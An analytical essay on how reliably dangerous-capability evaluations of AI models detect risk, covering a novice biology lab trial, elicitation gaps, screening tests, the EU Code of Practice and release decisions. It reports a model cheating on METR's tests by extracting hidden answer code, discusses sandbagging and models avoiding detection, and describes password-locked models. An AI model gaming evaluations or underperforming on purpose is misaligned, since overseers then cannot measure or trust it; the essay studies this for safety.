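Sampling error is a bigger problem when the test subjects are people, because each participant is expensive to test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of whether language models help novices do complex biology in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions.

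The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received a protocol or instructions on which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio between these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would be without them.

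So few people finished that Hong and colleagues decided afterwards to pool the evidence from all five tasks in the study in a Bayesian model. They estimated that access to language models raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also tended to get further, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the other group. The pooled estimate deserves some weight, but less than if the researchers had planned it in advance.

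The capability threshold determines what the trial rules out. If an official is worried about a model that triples a novice's chance of success at a typical task, the whole pooled interval is below the threshold, and the trial is good evidence that these models did not reach it with these users. If the official is worried about a doubling, the trial leaves the question open, and the verdict depends on which side has the burden of proof.

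Hong and colleagues planned their trial for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A rough calculation suggests that they would have needed about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

A larger trial would still have tested the same kind of user. In the group with language models, 40% of participants never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. An attacker with a year to practise might get much more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The trial also used models from mid-2025, two of which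 became available only partway through, so it can't set an upper limit on how much help models released in late 2026 could give.

The trial did expose an error in the other direction. Its models came from a generation that outperforms experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, so anyone relying on those tests would have expected novices to benefit far more than they did.

### Errors that more samples do not remove

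Weak elicitation can produce a precise answer that is wrong. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better tools and procedures, and it exploited 71% of those flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Running the original test thousands more times would only have narrowed the interval around 5%.

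Newer models show the same sensitivity to test conditions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle environments, with neutral software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Safeguards can also hide ability. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis concluded that safety filters had lowered the scores of Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of long professional tasks. When the firm left out the three fields in which the filters intervened, Astra rose from third place to first. A low biology score from a model with its filters on therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, because the filters may have lowered the score.

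Evaluation tasks may differ from the dangerous tasks they stand in for. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that failure at a proxy task clears a model only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If there is another route to the harm, failure proves little. For instance, an official who tests only for lateral movement through a network will miss a model that can talk a system administrator into handing over a password. To justify raising an alarm, success at the proxy should be enough to make success at the real task likely. Many tasks meet one of these conditions but not the other. The knowledge covered by a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen may be necessary for an amateur working alone, but the novices' trial suggests that it is far from sufficient.

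Some critics think that unrepresentative tasks mostly make models look too capable. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that evaluators favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out messier real work. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where models manage much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. His objection is reasonable for forecasts about ordinary research work, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can often tell at once whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't.

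A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. It could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators could then record 300 failures and correctly calculate an upper limit of 1% on its success rate, but that limit would apply only to its behaviour in tests. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June, it saw the model reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. However, the misbehaviour METR reports in its own tests was cheating, which raises a score. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. It said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

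Testers can try to overcome sandbagging by fine-tuning a model on examples of the task done well. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* accepts that this might work for known types of software flaw, but points out that there are no examples to train on for attacks that humans have not yet invented.

### One model, three time horizons

Evaluators may agree about what a model did but disagree about whether it should count. The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on this. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which it tracks for public models in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take humans between a few minutes and a day, and records how consistently it completes each one. From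 these results, METR calculates the length of task at which the model would succeed half the time. Task length means the time a human would need, however long the model takes.

METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR scored the results in three ways.

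| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are for the same model and use the same runs. The interval in the first row accounts for chance but not for the choice of how to treat cheating attempts, and it doesn't include either of the other estimates. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it isn't a neutral compromise.

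The best scoring rule probably depends on the threat. A model that breaks into a test environment to steal the answers has not shown that it can do the research task, so an official concerned about automated AI research has good reason to count the attempt as a failure. An official concerned about hacking may learn more from the break-in than from the task. Evaluators could help by choosing the rule for each threat before they see the results, and by publishing the figures under the other rules as well.

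METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion may well be right, but it is a judgement about the evidence as a whole, and nobody can attach an error rate to it.

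Imprecision matters less when a model is far from the threshold. In its earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The top of the range was nearly five times the bottom, but still less than a working day. Despite this wide range, METR judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement, partly because it found no important changes in how OpenAI had built and trained it.

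As models improve, they complete most of the tasks in a test, and evaluators run out of tasks hard enough to show where the models fail. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and changed its testing software. The new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, which is mildly encouraging. But in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks and stated that it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

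### Why sensitivity is hardly measurable

A confidence interval for a model's pass rate doesn't measure the evaluation's sensitivity, which is the share of dangerous models the evaluation detects. The direct way to measure sensitivity is to run the evaluation on models already known to be dangerous and count how many it misses.

The rule of three applies again, with models in place of attempts. If an evaluation caught all n dangerous models it was tested on, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be about 3/n. In the invented example, the evaluation could miss at most 3.6% of dangerous models. To show that it met this standard, evaluators would need to test it on about 80 dangerous models without a miss, or about 130 with one miss. An evaluation that caught ten out of ten would have shown only that its sensitivity is at least 74%.

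Nobody has 80 models known to be dangerous. To know that a model is dangerous, evaluators would need either a better test, which would make the original one unnecessary, or a real attack. Models from the same developer also share data and training methods, so 80 of them would provide less evidence than 80 independent models. And the models would have to be only slightly above the threshold, because a model far above it is easy to catch.

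Specificity is somewhat easier to measure. Evaluators can run a test on older models that almost everyone considers harmless and count the false alarms. The resulting estimate is useful, but it will be too high because weak old models are easier to clear than a new one just below the threshold.

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity using substitutes, such as models in which they have hidden an ability themselves. For example, they could train a model that is good at a certain task to fail unless the prompt contains a password, then give it to a testing team that doesn't have the password. If the team uncovers the ability in 45 of 50 such models, its estimated sensitivity to abilities hidden in this way is 90%. This method provides a known right answer, which almost nothing else in this field does, and the hidden ability can be harmless.

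This exercise has limits, however. Locked copies of the same original model are closely related. Suppose a team unlocks all 80 of its test models, but they are variants of eight originals, ten of each, with a ρ of 0.5. The 80 then count as about 15 independent models, and the result shows only that sensitivity is at least about 81%. A deliberately locked ability may also be easier or harder to recover than one that needs better tools, and it is difficult to know which. Above all, the exercise tests only elicitation. A team could unlock every model and still use tasks that have little to do with a real attack.

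Another substitute is to retest models that passed an evaluation, using later methods. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% exposed an earlier underestimate, but only by chance. Systematic retesting would show how often evaluators had underestimated models, though it would not reveal abilities that the later methods also missed.

Two teams could also test the same models separately. If the first team finds an ability in 20 models and the second finds it in 16 of those 20, the second team's sensitivity is roughly 80%. The true figure would be lower if the teams tend to miss the same models, as they probably would if they used similar tools. Any of these exercises would be better than assuming a sensitivity, but I don't expect them to distinguish a sensitivity of 96% from one of 90%, and in the invented example that difference determined whether the test was useful.

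### Do evaluations give only lower bounds?

Barnett and Thiergart, who also wrote *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations give only lower bounds on a model's capabilities because of the elicitation problem. When a model fails a task, the testers may not have found the right prompt, tools or training data, and there is no principled way to tell when they have found them. A model that is fairly good at each part of a dangerous task might even learn what it lacks from material in its prompt.

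An upper bound on a model's capability needs a premise about elicitation, but some such premises are very safe. For example, hardly anyone believes that a model that cannot write a ten-line program could take over a corporate network if it were prompted better. The dependence on a premise matters most for models near the threshold, because a modest improvement in elicitation could push them past it.

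It also applies more strongly to some threats than to others. If the worry is misuse, evaluators only have to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as attackers could, and they may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think this could in principle justify a claim of adequate elicitation, but they doubt that current evaluations achieve it, and they expect evaluators to struggle to match a well-resourced state. If the worry is a model that acts on its own, Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the claim, because the model might use abilities that no human tester has discovered.

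One reply is that developers can state and defend the missing premises, as Barnett and Thiergart themselves propose in *Declare and Justify*. For an existing model, a developer would have to argue that it has considered all the relevant threats, that its proxy tasks are valid and that its elicitation is adequate. Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability does. Outside experts would review the developer's case, and development would stop if the arguments were inadequate.

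This proposal is stricter than it may first appear, because Barnett and Thiergart believe that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified. It also leaves the question of accuracy to the reviewers. They say the assumptions should hold with "very high probability" for high-risk systems, but give no figure. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the three assumptions about an existing model, and the assumptions are independent, there is a 14% chance that at least one is false. A false assumption removes the developer's reason for calling the model safe, though it doesn't make the model dangerous. To keep the chance of a false assumption below 1%, the developer would have to be about 99.7% sure of each.

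### Sizing a safety margin

The other reply is to leave room for error. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* contains a simple model that shows why the alarm has to be set below the danger level. Its tests never exaggerate, so the highest level of danger they detect is at or below the true one. If they detect danger at a constant rate r per unit on some scale, the probability that a model at level y sets off an alarm at level a is

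1 − exp(−r(y − a)).

The chance of an alarm is zero for a model exactly at the alarm level and reaches 95% only when the model is about 3/r above it. Evaluators who want a 95% chance of an alarm by the time a model becomes dangerous should therefore set the alarm level 3/r below the danger level. Less sensitive tests need a wider margin. According to the paper, the detection rate is usually difficult to estimate, so in practice developers choose margins in units they can observe.

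One such unit is effective compute. Suppose a developer expects an easier warning ability to appear before the dangerous one, which it thinks would take at least six times as much effective compute. If the developer tests after every fourfold increase, a warning ability that appears just after one test should show up in the next, with some margin left before the dangerous ability appears. But if the real gap is threefold, both abilities could appear between two tests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* adds that the two abilities might appear together, for example because one improvement in elicitation unlocks both. A margin in training compute doesn't protect against that, because abilities can improve without further training, as GPT-4 Turbo's ability to exploit software flaws did.

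Margins in months can also cover new tools and methods, which arrive over time, but they depend on a forecast. As an invented example, suppose the danger level is a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and time horizons double every four months. On METR's usual scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol would be about 15 months below the danger level, or eight months below if its time horizon were 40 hours, the top of the confidence interval. If METR discarded the cheating attempts, the distance would be less than five months. If it counted them as successes, the model would already be above the danger level. Whether the model met a developer's six-month margin could therefore depend on the scoring rule.

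The forecasts are unreliable too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns the length of task that models can do without writing out their reasoning. Its researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that this length could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 (their median prediction). They roughly estimate that it is probably 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, which was released in September 2026. A developer that had set its margin by the earlier forecast would have used it up more than a year early. For ordinary work, by contrast, Naam reports that the length of real tasks that models could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

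A developer can also build in a margin by lowering the cut-off on the test score. Suppose a success rate of 10% would be dangerous, and the developer thinks better elicitation could triple a model's success rate before the next test. It should then require evidence that the current rate is below about 3.3%, which takes roughly 90 independent failures instead of 30. If elicitation could raise the rate fourteenfold, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo, the cut-off would be about 0.7%, and the developer would need more than 400 failures. Tests built from a few related exercises will rarely be large enough to support such margins.

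Developers could base the margin on their own records. Each time someone gets a higher score from a model than the original evaluation did, the developer can record the difference. If it has 19 such records and the next improvement comes from the same distribution, that improvement has only a one-in-20 chance of being larger than all of them, so the largest is a defensible margin at 95% confidence. The records would have to include models that improved little or not at all, and a new method of training or elicitation could make the old records a poor guide.

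## Screening tests and full evaluations

A test large enough to support a wide safety margin is expensive, and a developer trains many versions of each model, so nobody could repeat the novices' laboratory trial for every version. Evaluators can instead use a cheap screening test to clear the models that plainly lack a dangerous capability, and run a full evaluation only on the others.

The two tests need different kinds of accuracy because their mistakes have different consequences. If the screen flags a harmless model, the full evaluation can still clear it, and the only loss is the expense of that evaluation, but if the screen clears a dangerous model, nobody tests it again. As Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) point out in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, a false negative on the first test prevents the second from taking place, so the second test's sensitivity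 makes no difference. According to *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, HIV programmes typically use a similar sequence, beginning with a highly sensitive test and keeping a highly specific one, which may cost more, for people who test positive.

### Failure at an easy task

Evaluators can make a screen sensitive by making its task easier than the real one. For example, they might show a model the few lines of code that contain a security flaw and ask it only to exploit the flaw. A model that fails with this much help is unlikely to manage without it, but one that succeeds may still be unable to find flaws by itself.

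Suppose such a screen flags 99% of dangerous models but clears only 60% of harmless ones. As in the earlier invented example, the prior probability of danger is 20%, and the official should clear a model only if that probability falls to 1% or less. If a model fails the easy task, the odds that it is dangerous are divided by 60 and the probability falls to 0.4%, so the official can clear it at once. If it succeeds, the odds are multiplied by only about 2.5 and the probability rises to 38%, which is a reason to test the model further but weak evidence that it is dangerous.

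This reasoning works only if a model must be able to do the easy task to do the dangerous one, the condition Barnett and Thiergart set for proxy tasks. Tests of general ability may not meet it. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the European Commission's research centre, proposes cheap tests of general capability for all general-purpose models, with costlier safety tests mainly for those above a threshold. Vanschoren accepts that a model with unremarkable general scores could still help with cyberattacks, and so makes exceptions for models meant for sensitive fields and for those that show warning signs of manipulation or loss of control. These exceptions could still miss a mediocre all-round model that is good at attacking networks, so a separate screen for each threat would be safer.

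### Two tests in series

Suppose the full evaluation has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, and the errors of the two tests are independent. The procedure catches a dangerous model only if both tests flag it, so the sensitivities multiply:

0.99 × 0.95 = 94.05%.

It restricts a harmless model only if both tests raise a false alarm, so the combined specificity is

1 − (0.40 × 0.10) = 96%.

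Of 1,000 models, 200 of them dangerous, the tests would sort roughly as follows.

| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the screen | 2 | 480 |
| Flagged by the screen, cleared by the full evaluation | 10 | 288 |
| Flagged by both | 188 | 32 |

At the combination's specificity of 96%, the decision rule requires a sensitivity of about 96.1%, which the combination does not reach. About 1.5% of the models it clears are dangerous. If evaluators skipped the screen and gave all 1,000 models the full evaluation, they would miss 10 dangerous models instead of 12, but they would raise 80 false alarms instead of 32 and run nearly twice as many full evaluations. A better screen could not raise the sensitivity enough, because two tests in series never catch more dangerous models than the less sensitive test catches alone.

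The average of 1.5% also combines two very different groups of cleared models. Of the models that the screen cleared, 0.4% are dangerous, compared with 3.3% of those that the screen flagged and the full evaluation then cleared. An official who knows both results for each model should clear only the first group.

The screen raises the sensitivity that the full evaluation needs from 96.4% to 98.5%, because removing most of the harmless models raises the prior probability of danger from 20% to 38%. This full evaluation has a sensitivity of only 95%, so the official should restrict every model that the screen flags, whatever the full evaluation finds, and could save money by skipping it. For a less serious capability with a cut-off of 10%, the same two tests would be accurate enough for the official to clear both groups.

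Evaluators could instead give the second test to the models that the first one cleared. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, compared the two arrangements for Covid-19, using a rapid test with 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity and a laboratory test with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. They simulated 100,000 people, of whom 20,000 were infected. Retesting those with a positive result found 12,600 of the infected and wrongly flagged 48 healthy people. Retesting those with a negative result found 19,400 but wrongly flagged 3,952. For AI models, retesting the cleared ones makes sense when the screening test is not sensitive enough to clear them by itself.

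### When both tests share a blind spot

Researchers who combine medical tests commonly assume that the tests' errors are independent. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, they do so because the assumption simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically don't report how one test's results depend on another's. But tests that work in similar ways tend to make the same mistakes, as *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* notes of tests for animal diseases. A developer's screen and its full evaluation may well use the same prompts and software, and the same team may have written both.

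For tests in series, shared misses make the combined sensitivity higher than the product of the two sensitivities. The formula in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, adds a term for this overlap. If the full evaluation would miss every dangerous model that the screen misses, the two together catch 95% rather than 94.05%, because more of the full evaluation's misses are models the screen had already let through. Shared false alarms hurt the developer and could lower the combined specificity from 96% to as little as 90%.

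More seriously, a blind spot shared by both tests can make the sensitivity estimates wrong. Suppose 20 of the 200 dangerous models show their ability only with a software tool that neither test provides, and the evaluators estimated the sensitivities of 99% and 95% using models that don't need it. They would expect to catch 188 of the 200 but would catch only about 169, or 85%. Retesting the cleared models with the same full evaluation would find none of the 20.

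The evaluators probably wouldn't notice either. *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* explains that people who test negative in disease screening do not usually get the definitive test, so nobody counts the missed cases. A developer could check a random sample of the models its screen cleared, but it would need another team with different tools and tasks to find this kind of error.

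### How much testing is proportionate

In the European Union, the choice between a cheap test and an expensive one is also a legal question, because regulators must act proportionately. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues apply this principle to the evaluations that the EU's AI Act requires in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (*Science*, February 2026). A regulator may demand an evaluation only if the evaluation is suitable, necessary and balanced.

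A suitable evaluation reaches a minimum level of effectiveness, which Mougan and colleagues measure by how much it reveals about the risk in question. They propose four criteria for judging this:

- Realistic: the test reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and human behaviour.
- Sensitive: it can detect meaningful changes in a model's performance, which is difficult if the tasks are much too easy or too hard.
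- Specific: it has a close enough connection to the risk, for instance because it measures an ability that attackers need.
- Rigorous: it follows measurement science and gives valid, reliable results.

"Sensitive" and "specific" have different meanings here than in statistics. A test could detect every small improvement in a model and still miss many dangerous models, and none of the four criteria limits how many it may miss.

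An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome evaluation is at least as effective. The burden includes both the cost of developing and running the test and how intrusive it is, for example if evaluators need access to sensitive parts of a model or have to interrupt its deployment. An evaluation is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh the information it provides. This depends on the latest estimate of the model's risk, how confident people are in that estimate, the provider's size and release strategy, and the extent to which the provider created its own constraints.

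Mougan and colleagues illustrate the three requirements with a graph of effectiveness against burden. Each testing method is a curve, and each point on it is one possible evaluation, since evaluators can run the same method with more samples or better tools. Suitability rules out the points below a minimum level of effectiveness. Necessity leaves only the frontier, where a more effective evaluation is always more burdensome. Balancing means choosing a point on that frontier.

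Their case study concerns an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software, and compares three methods:

- HonestCyberEval shows the model the relevant pieces of code, into which its designers have inserted flaws. It is cheap to set up and run. Failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of risk.
- BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, so scores are less likely to cluster near zero or the maximum. Evaluators have to set up and coordinate several systems.
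- CyberGym covers more flaws, and more varied ones, in realistic tasks that run from discovery to exploitation. The larger number of tasks gives firmer statistics, and it appears to be the most expensive of the three.

Mougan and colleagues judge that each method is the least burdensome way to reach some level of effectiveness, so each is on the frontier. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first, and the others if there were signs of higher risk. Testing would continue until the evaluators were confident enough in their estimate. This is also how Mougan and colleagues reconcile proportionality with the EU's precautionary principle.

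The case study ranks the methods qualitatively and gives no costs or miss rates. It uses HonestCyberEval as a screen, which is plausible, but someone would have to check that models that cannot exploit inserted flaws also cannot exploit natural ones. Nine of the 22 authors, including both lead authors, work at the European AI Office, which assesses whether providers comply with the Act, though they write in a personal capacity. Another author co-wrote HonestCyberEval. The article is useful evidence of how people at the regulator think, but it is not official policy or an outsider's assessment.

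Mougan and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet determined the minimum informational value that makes an evaluation suitable. Without a minimum, a regulator can rank evaluations but cannot tell whether even the best of them is good enough. For a screen that clears models, the decision rule would provide a minimum. With the costs and prior of the invented example and a specificity of 60%, the screen would need a sensitivity of at least 97.6%. A regulator would first have to commit to a cost ratio and a prior, and then accept a reasoned estimate of sensitivity, since direct measurement is rarely possible.

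### Lighter tests in the EU Code of Practice

The EU already has a version of this approach. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how providers of the most advanced models can meet their safety duties under the AI Act. The Code was published in July 2025, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool and an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

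Providers who sign the Code agree to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. They choose and justify the trigger points for these tests, which might be a date, an amount of training compute or a change in who has access. The tests don't have to meet the Code's standards of rigour for full evaluations. Depending on the results, the provider broadens or deepens its assessment, or carries out a full assessment.

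A model must undergo a full assessment before it goes on the market, whatever the lighter tests show. A miss at a trigger point during development is therefore less final than a miss in an ordinary screen, because the full assessment may still catch the dangerous ability, though the developer's own staff may be using the model in the meantime. Testing at several trigger points also gives several chances to catch a dangerous model. But *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* explains that repeating a test leads to an accurate answer only if the errors are independent. The same automated test will probably miss the same ability in successive versions of a model.

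The Code comes closer to clearing models by a cheap test in its rule for "similarly safe or safer" models. A provider compares its model with a safe reference model, separately for each risk. The reference must have been through the full assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The provider must also know it well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies if

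- the provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm,
- it scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant "light-weight benchmarks", which must be at least state of the art, and
- no known difference between the models is likely to increase the risk materially.

A model that qualifies does not need independent external evaluation for that risk, and its provider does not have to give outsiders free access to monitor it after release. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the provider also does not have to update its report to the AI Office every six months. The provider must still run its own evaluations and justify the comparison in the report.

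The rule saves effort where little is at stake, as with a smaller version of a model that has already had a full assessment. But any mistake about the reference carries over to every model that relies on it. If the reference loses its status, the provider has up to six months to find another or take on the full duties. Small increases in capability could also add up over successive comparisons. The Code allows providers to disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and its criteria don't clearly prevent a model that qualified in this way from serving as the next reference. Five increases of two percentage points each would total ten points. Also comparing each new model with the original reference would prevent this.

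Two models with equal scores may also differ in capability. If each solves 30 of 100 independent tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between their true success rates extends nearly 13 points in either direction. Yet a strict reading of the rule would exclude almost every model. On five independent benchmarks, a model exactly as capable as the reference would score higher on at least one about 97% of the time. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on what counts as "negligible". The Code gives no figure, though it does require a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error.

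### Benchmarks at their ceiling

The comparison fails when the reference model already solves nearly every task. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, each of which would take a human at most two hours, and both models solve 98. The new model might also be able to complete attacks that would take a human a week, which the reference model cannot, but the benchmark has no tasks long enough to reveal this. Such a test does much less harm as an ordinary screen, where it flags every model and the developer wastes money on full evaluations. Under the EU rule, the two models tie, which counts in favour of fewer duties.

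The Code's other conditions offer some protection. A provider that trained the new model with far more compute would know of a difference that could increase the risk, and a benchmark that no longer separates models is hardly state of the art. However, the provider makes these judgements first and saves money if it decides in its own favour. The benchmarks also have to be light-weight, and quick tests are often the first that models master. Anthropic said in February that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, which suggests that few suitable benchmarks may be left for comparing the strongest models, at least in biology.

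Vanschoren expects static safety benchmarks to become obsolete as models advance and suggests updating them every six months. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked for regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years. That would be too slow for benchmarks, but the Code doesn't name any, so providers can replace them without waiting for a review.

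A better comparison would use tasks that the reference model reliably fails. If the new model failed all of 60 independent attempts at such tasks, the rule of three would put its success rate on them below about 5%, with 95% confidence. If evaluators can no longer find enough tasks that the reference model fails, they have no basis for treating the new model as similarly safe, and it should get the full evaluation.

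## Restricted access, public release and open weights

Even a full evaluation only describes the model, so the developer still has to decide who may use it and in what form. The same evaluation error does far more harm in some forms of release than in others. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes the safety commitments that 16 AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, which let a company define its thresholds by safeguards and deployment context as well as by capability. Accuracy standards can also vary with these factors.

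### What a missed capability costs

A public service is open to anyone who can create an account, including people who intend harm. A developer that admits only a few thousand security professionals after checking their identity will let in far fewer attackers, but probably still some, because thieves can take over vetted accounts and vetted users can be dishonest. The risk also depends on safeguards. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, block answers with filters and ban accounts, but anyone who holds the weights can train away the refusals and run the model without monitoring.

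In a hypothetical example, a public service has 20 million users, 100 of whom want to mount a serious attack. Its safeguards stop 90 of them, so ten get useful help. A restricted programme has 10,000 users and no safeguards, and its vetting lets through one attacker, who gets useful help. If the developer publishes the weights, all 100 attackers get useful help. A missed capability would then do about ten times as much harm on the public service as in the restricted programme, and about 100 times as much if the weights were published.

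These proportions leave out time. A developer can switch off a service quickly. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that Anthropic took two new models offline in June, days after unveiling them, to comply with a US government directive. If a missed capability would cause steady harm for two years, but the developer notices after three months and withdraws the model, the harm is an eighth of what it would have been. Withdrawal doesn't undo what has already happened. For example, an attacker who found a flaw in a power company's network in the first week still knows about it. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't stop further harm either.

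### The same test under three standards

Under the decision rule, these differences lead to different required sensitivities. The table uses the 20% prior and 90% specificity from the earlier example, with an invented cost ratio for each form of release. The last column gives the number of known dangerous models that the evaluation would have to identify, without missing any, to show with 95% confidence that it meets the required sensitivity.

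| Form of release | Cost of wrongly clearing to cost of wrongly restricting | Highest acceptable probability of danger | Required sensitivity | Known dangerous models to catch without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | 9 to 1 | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Public access | 99 to 1 | 1% | 96.4% | about 80 |
| Open weights | 999 to 1 | 0.1% | 99.64% | about 830 |

An evaluation with a sensitivity of 90% would be good enough for the restricted programme but not for the other two. For open weights, hardly any realistic evaluation would be good enough by itself, and the developer would also need a low prior probability that the model is dangerous. With a sensitivity of 95%, a pass would justify publishing the weights only if that prior was below about 1.8%, a level at which few people would have worried about the model anyway.

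The required sensitivities differ between the rows only because the ratios do, and the ratios are invented. At 50 to 1, restricted access would require a sensitivity of 92.8%, and at 3 to 1 the developer could admit its vetted users without any test. A ratio as low as 9 to 1 also depends on good vetting. If the programme let in ten attackers instead of one, a miss would do as much harm as on the public service, and the required sensitivity would be 96.4% for both.

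The harm from wrongly restricting a model also varies. Security teams may suffer more than ordinary users when they can't use a capable model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers have complained about Daybreak Blue, the defenders' tier of OpenAI's access programme. They think its limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. If they are right, restriction harms defenders considerably and does little to hinder attackers, and both effects lower the ratio of the harm from wrongly releasing a model to the harm from wrongly restricting it.

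The ratio also depends on the alternative to public release. A developer that decides against a public release will often restrict access instead, so the harm from a miss and the benefit of wider use should both be measured relative to restricted access. Officials who compare public release with no release at all will misjudge both.

### Reasons not to relax the standard for vetted users

Restricted access means fewer people have the model, but they often have a more dangerous version of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, with its normal safeguards, completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code demonstrating that an attacker could use a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, a form of restricted access, it completed 92%. On requests for simulated attacks of the kind that companies commission against themselves, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.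 Daybreak Blue users still got full answers to only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests.

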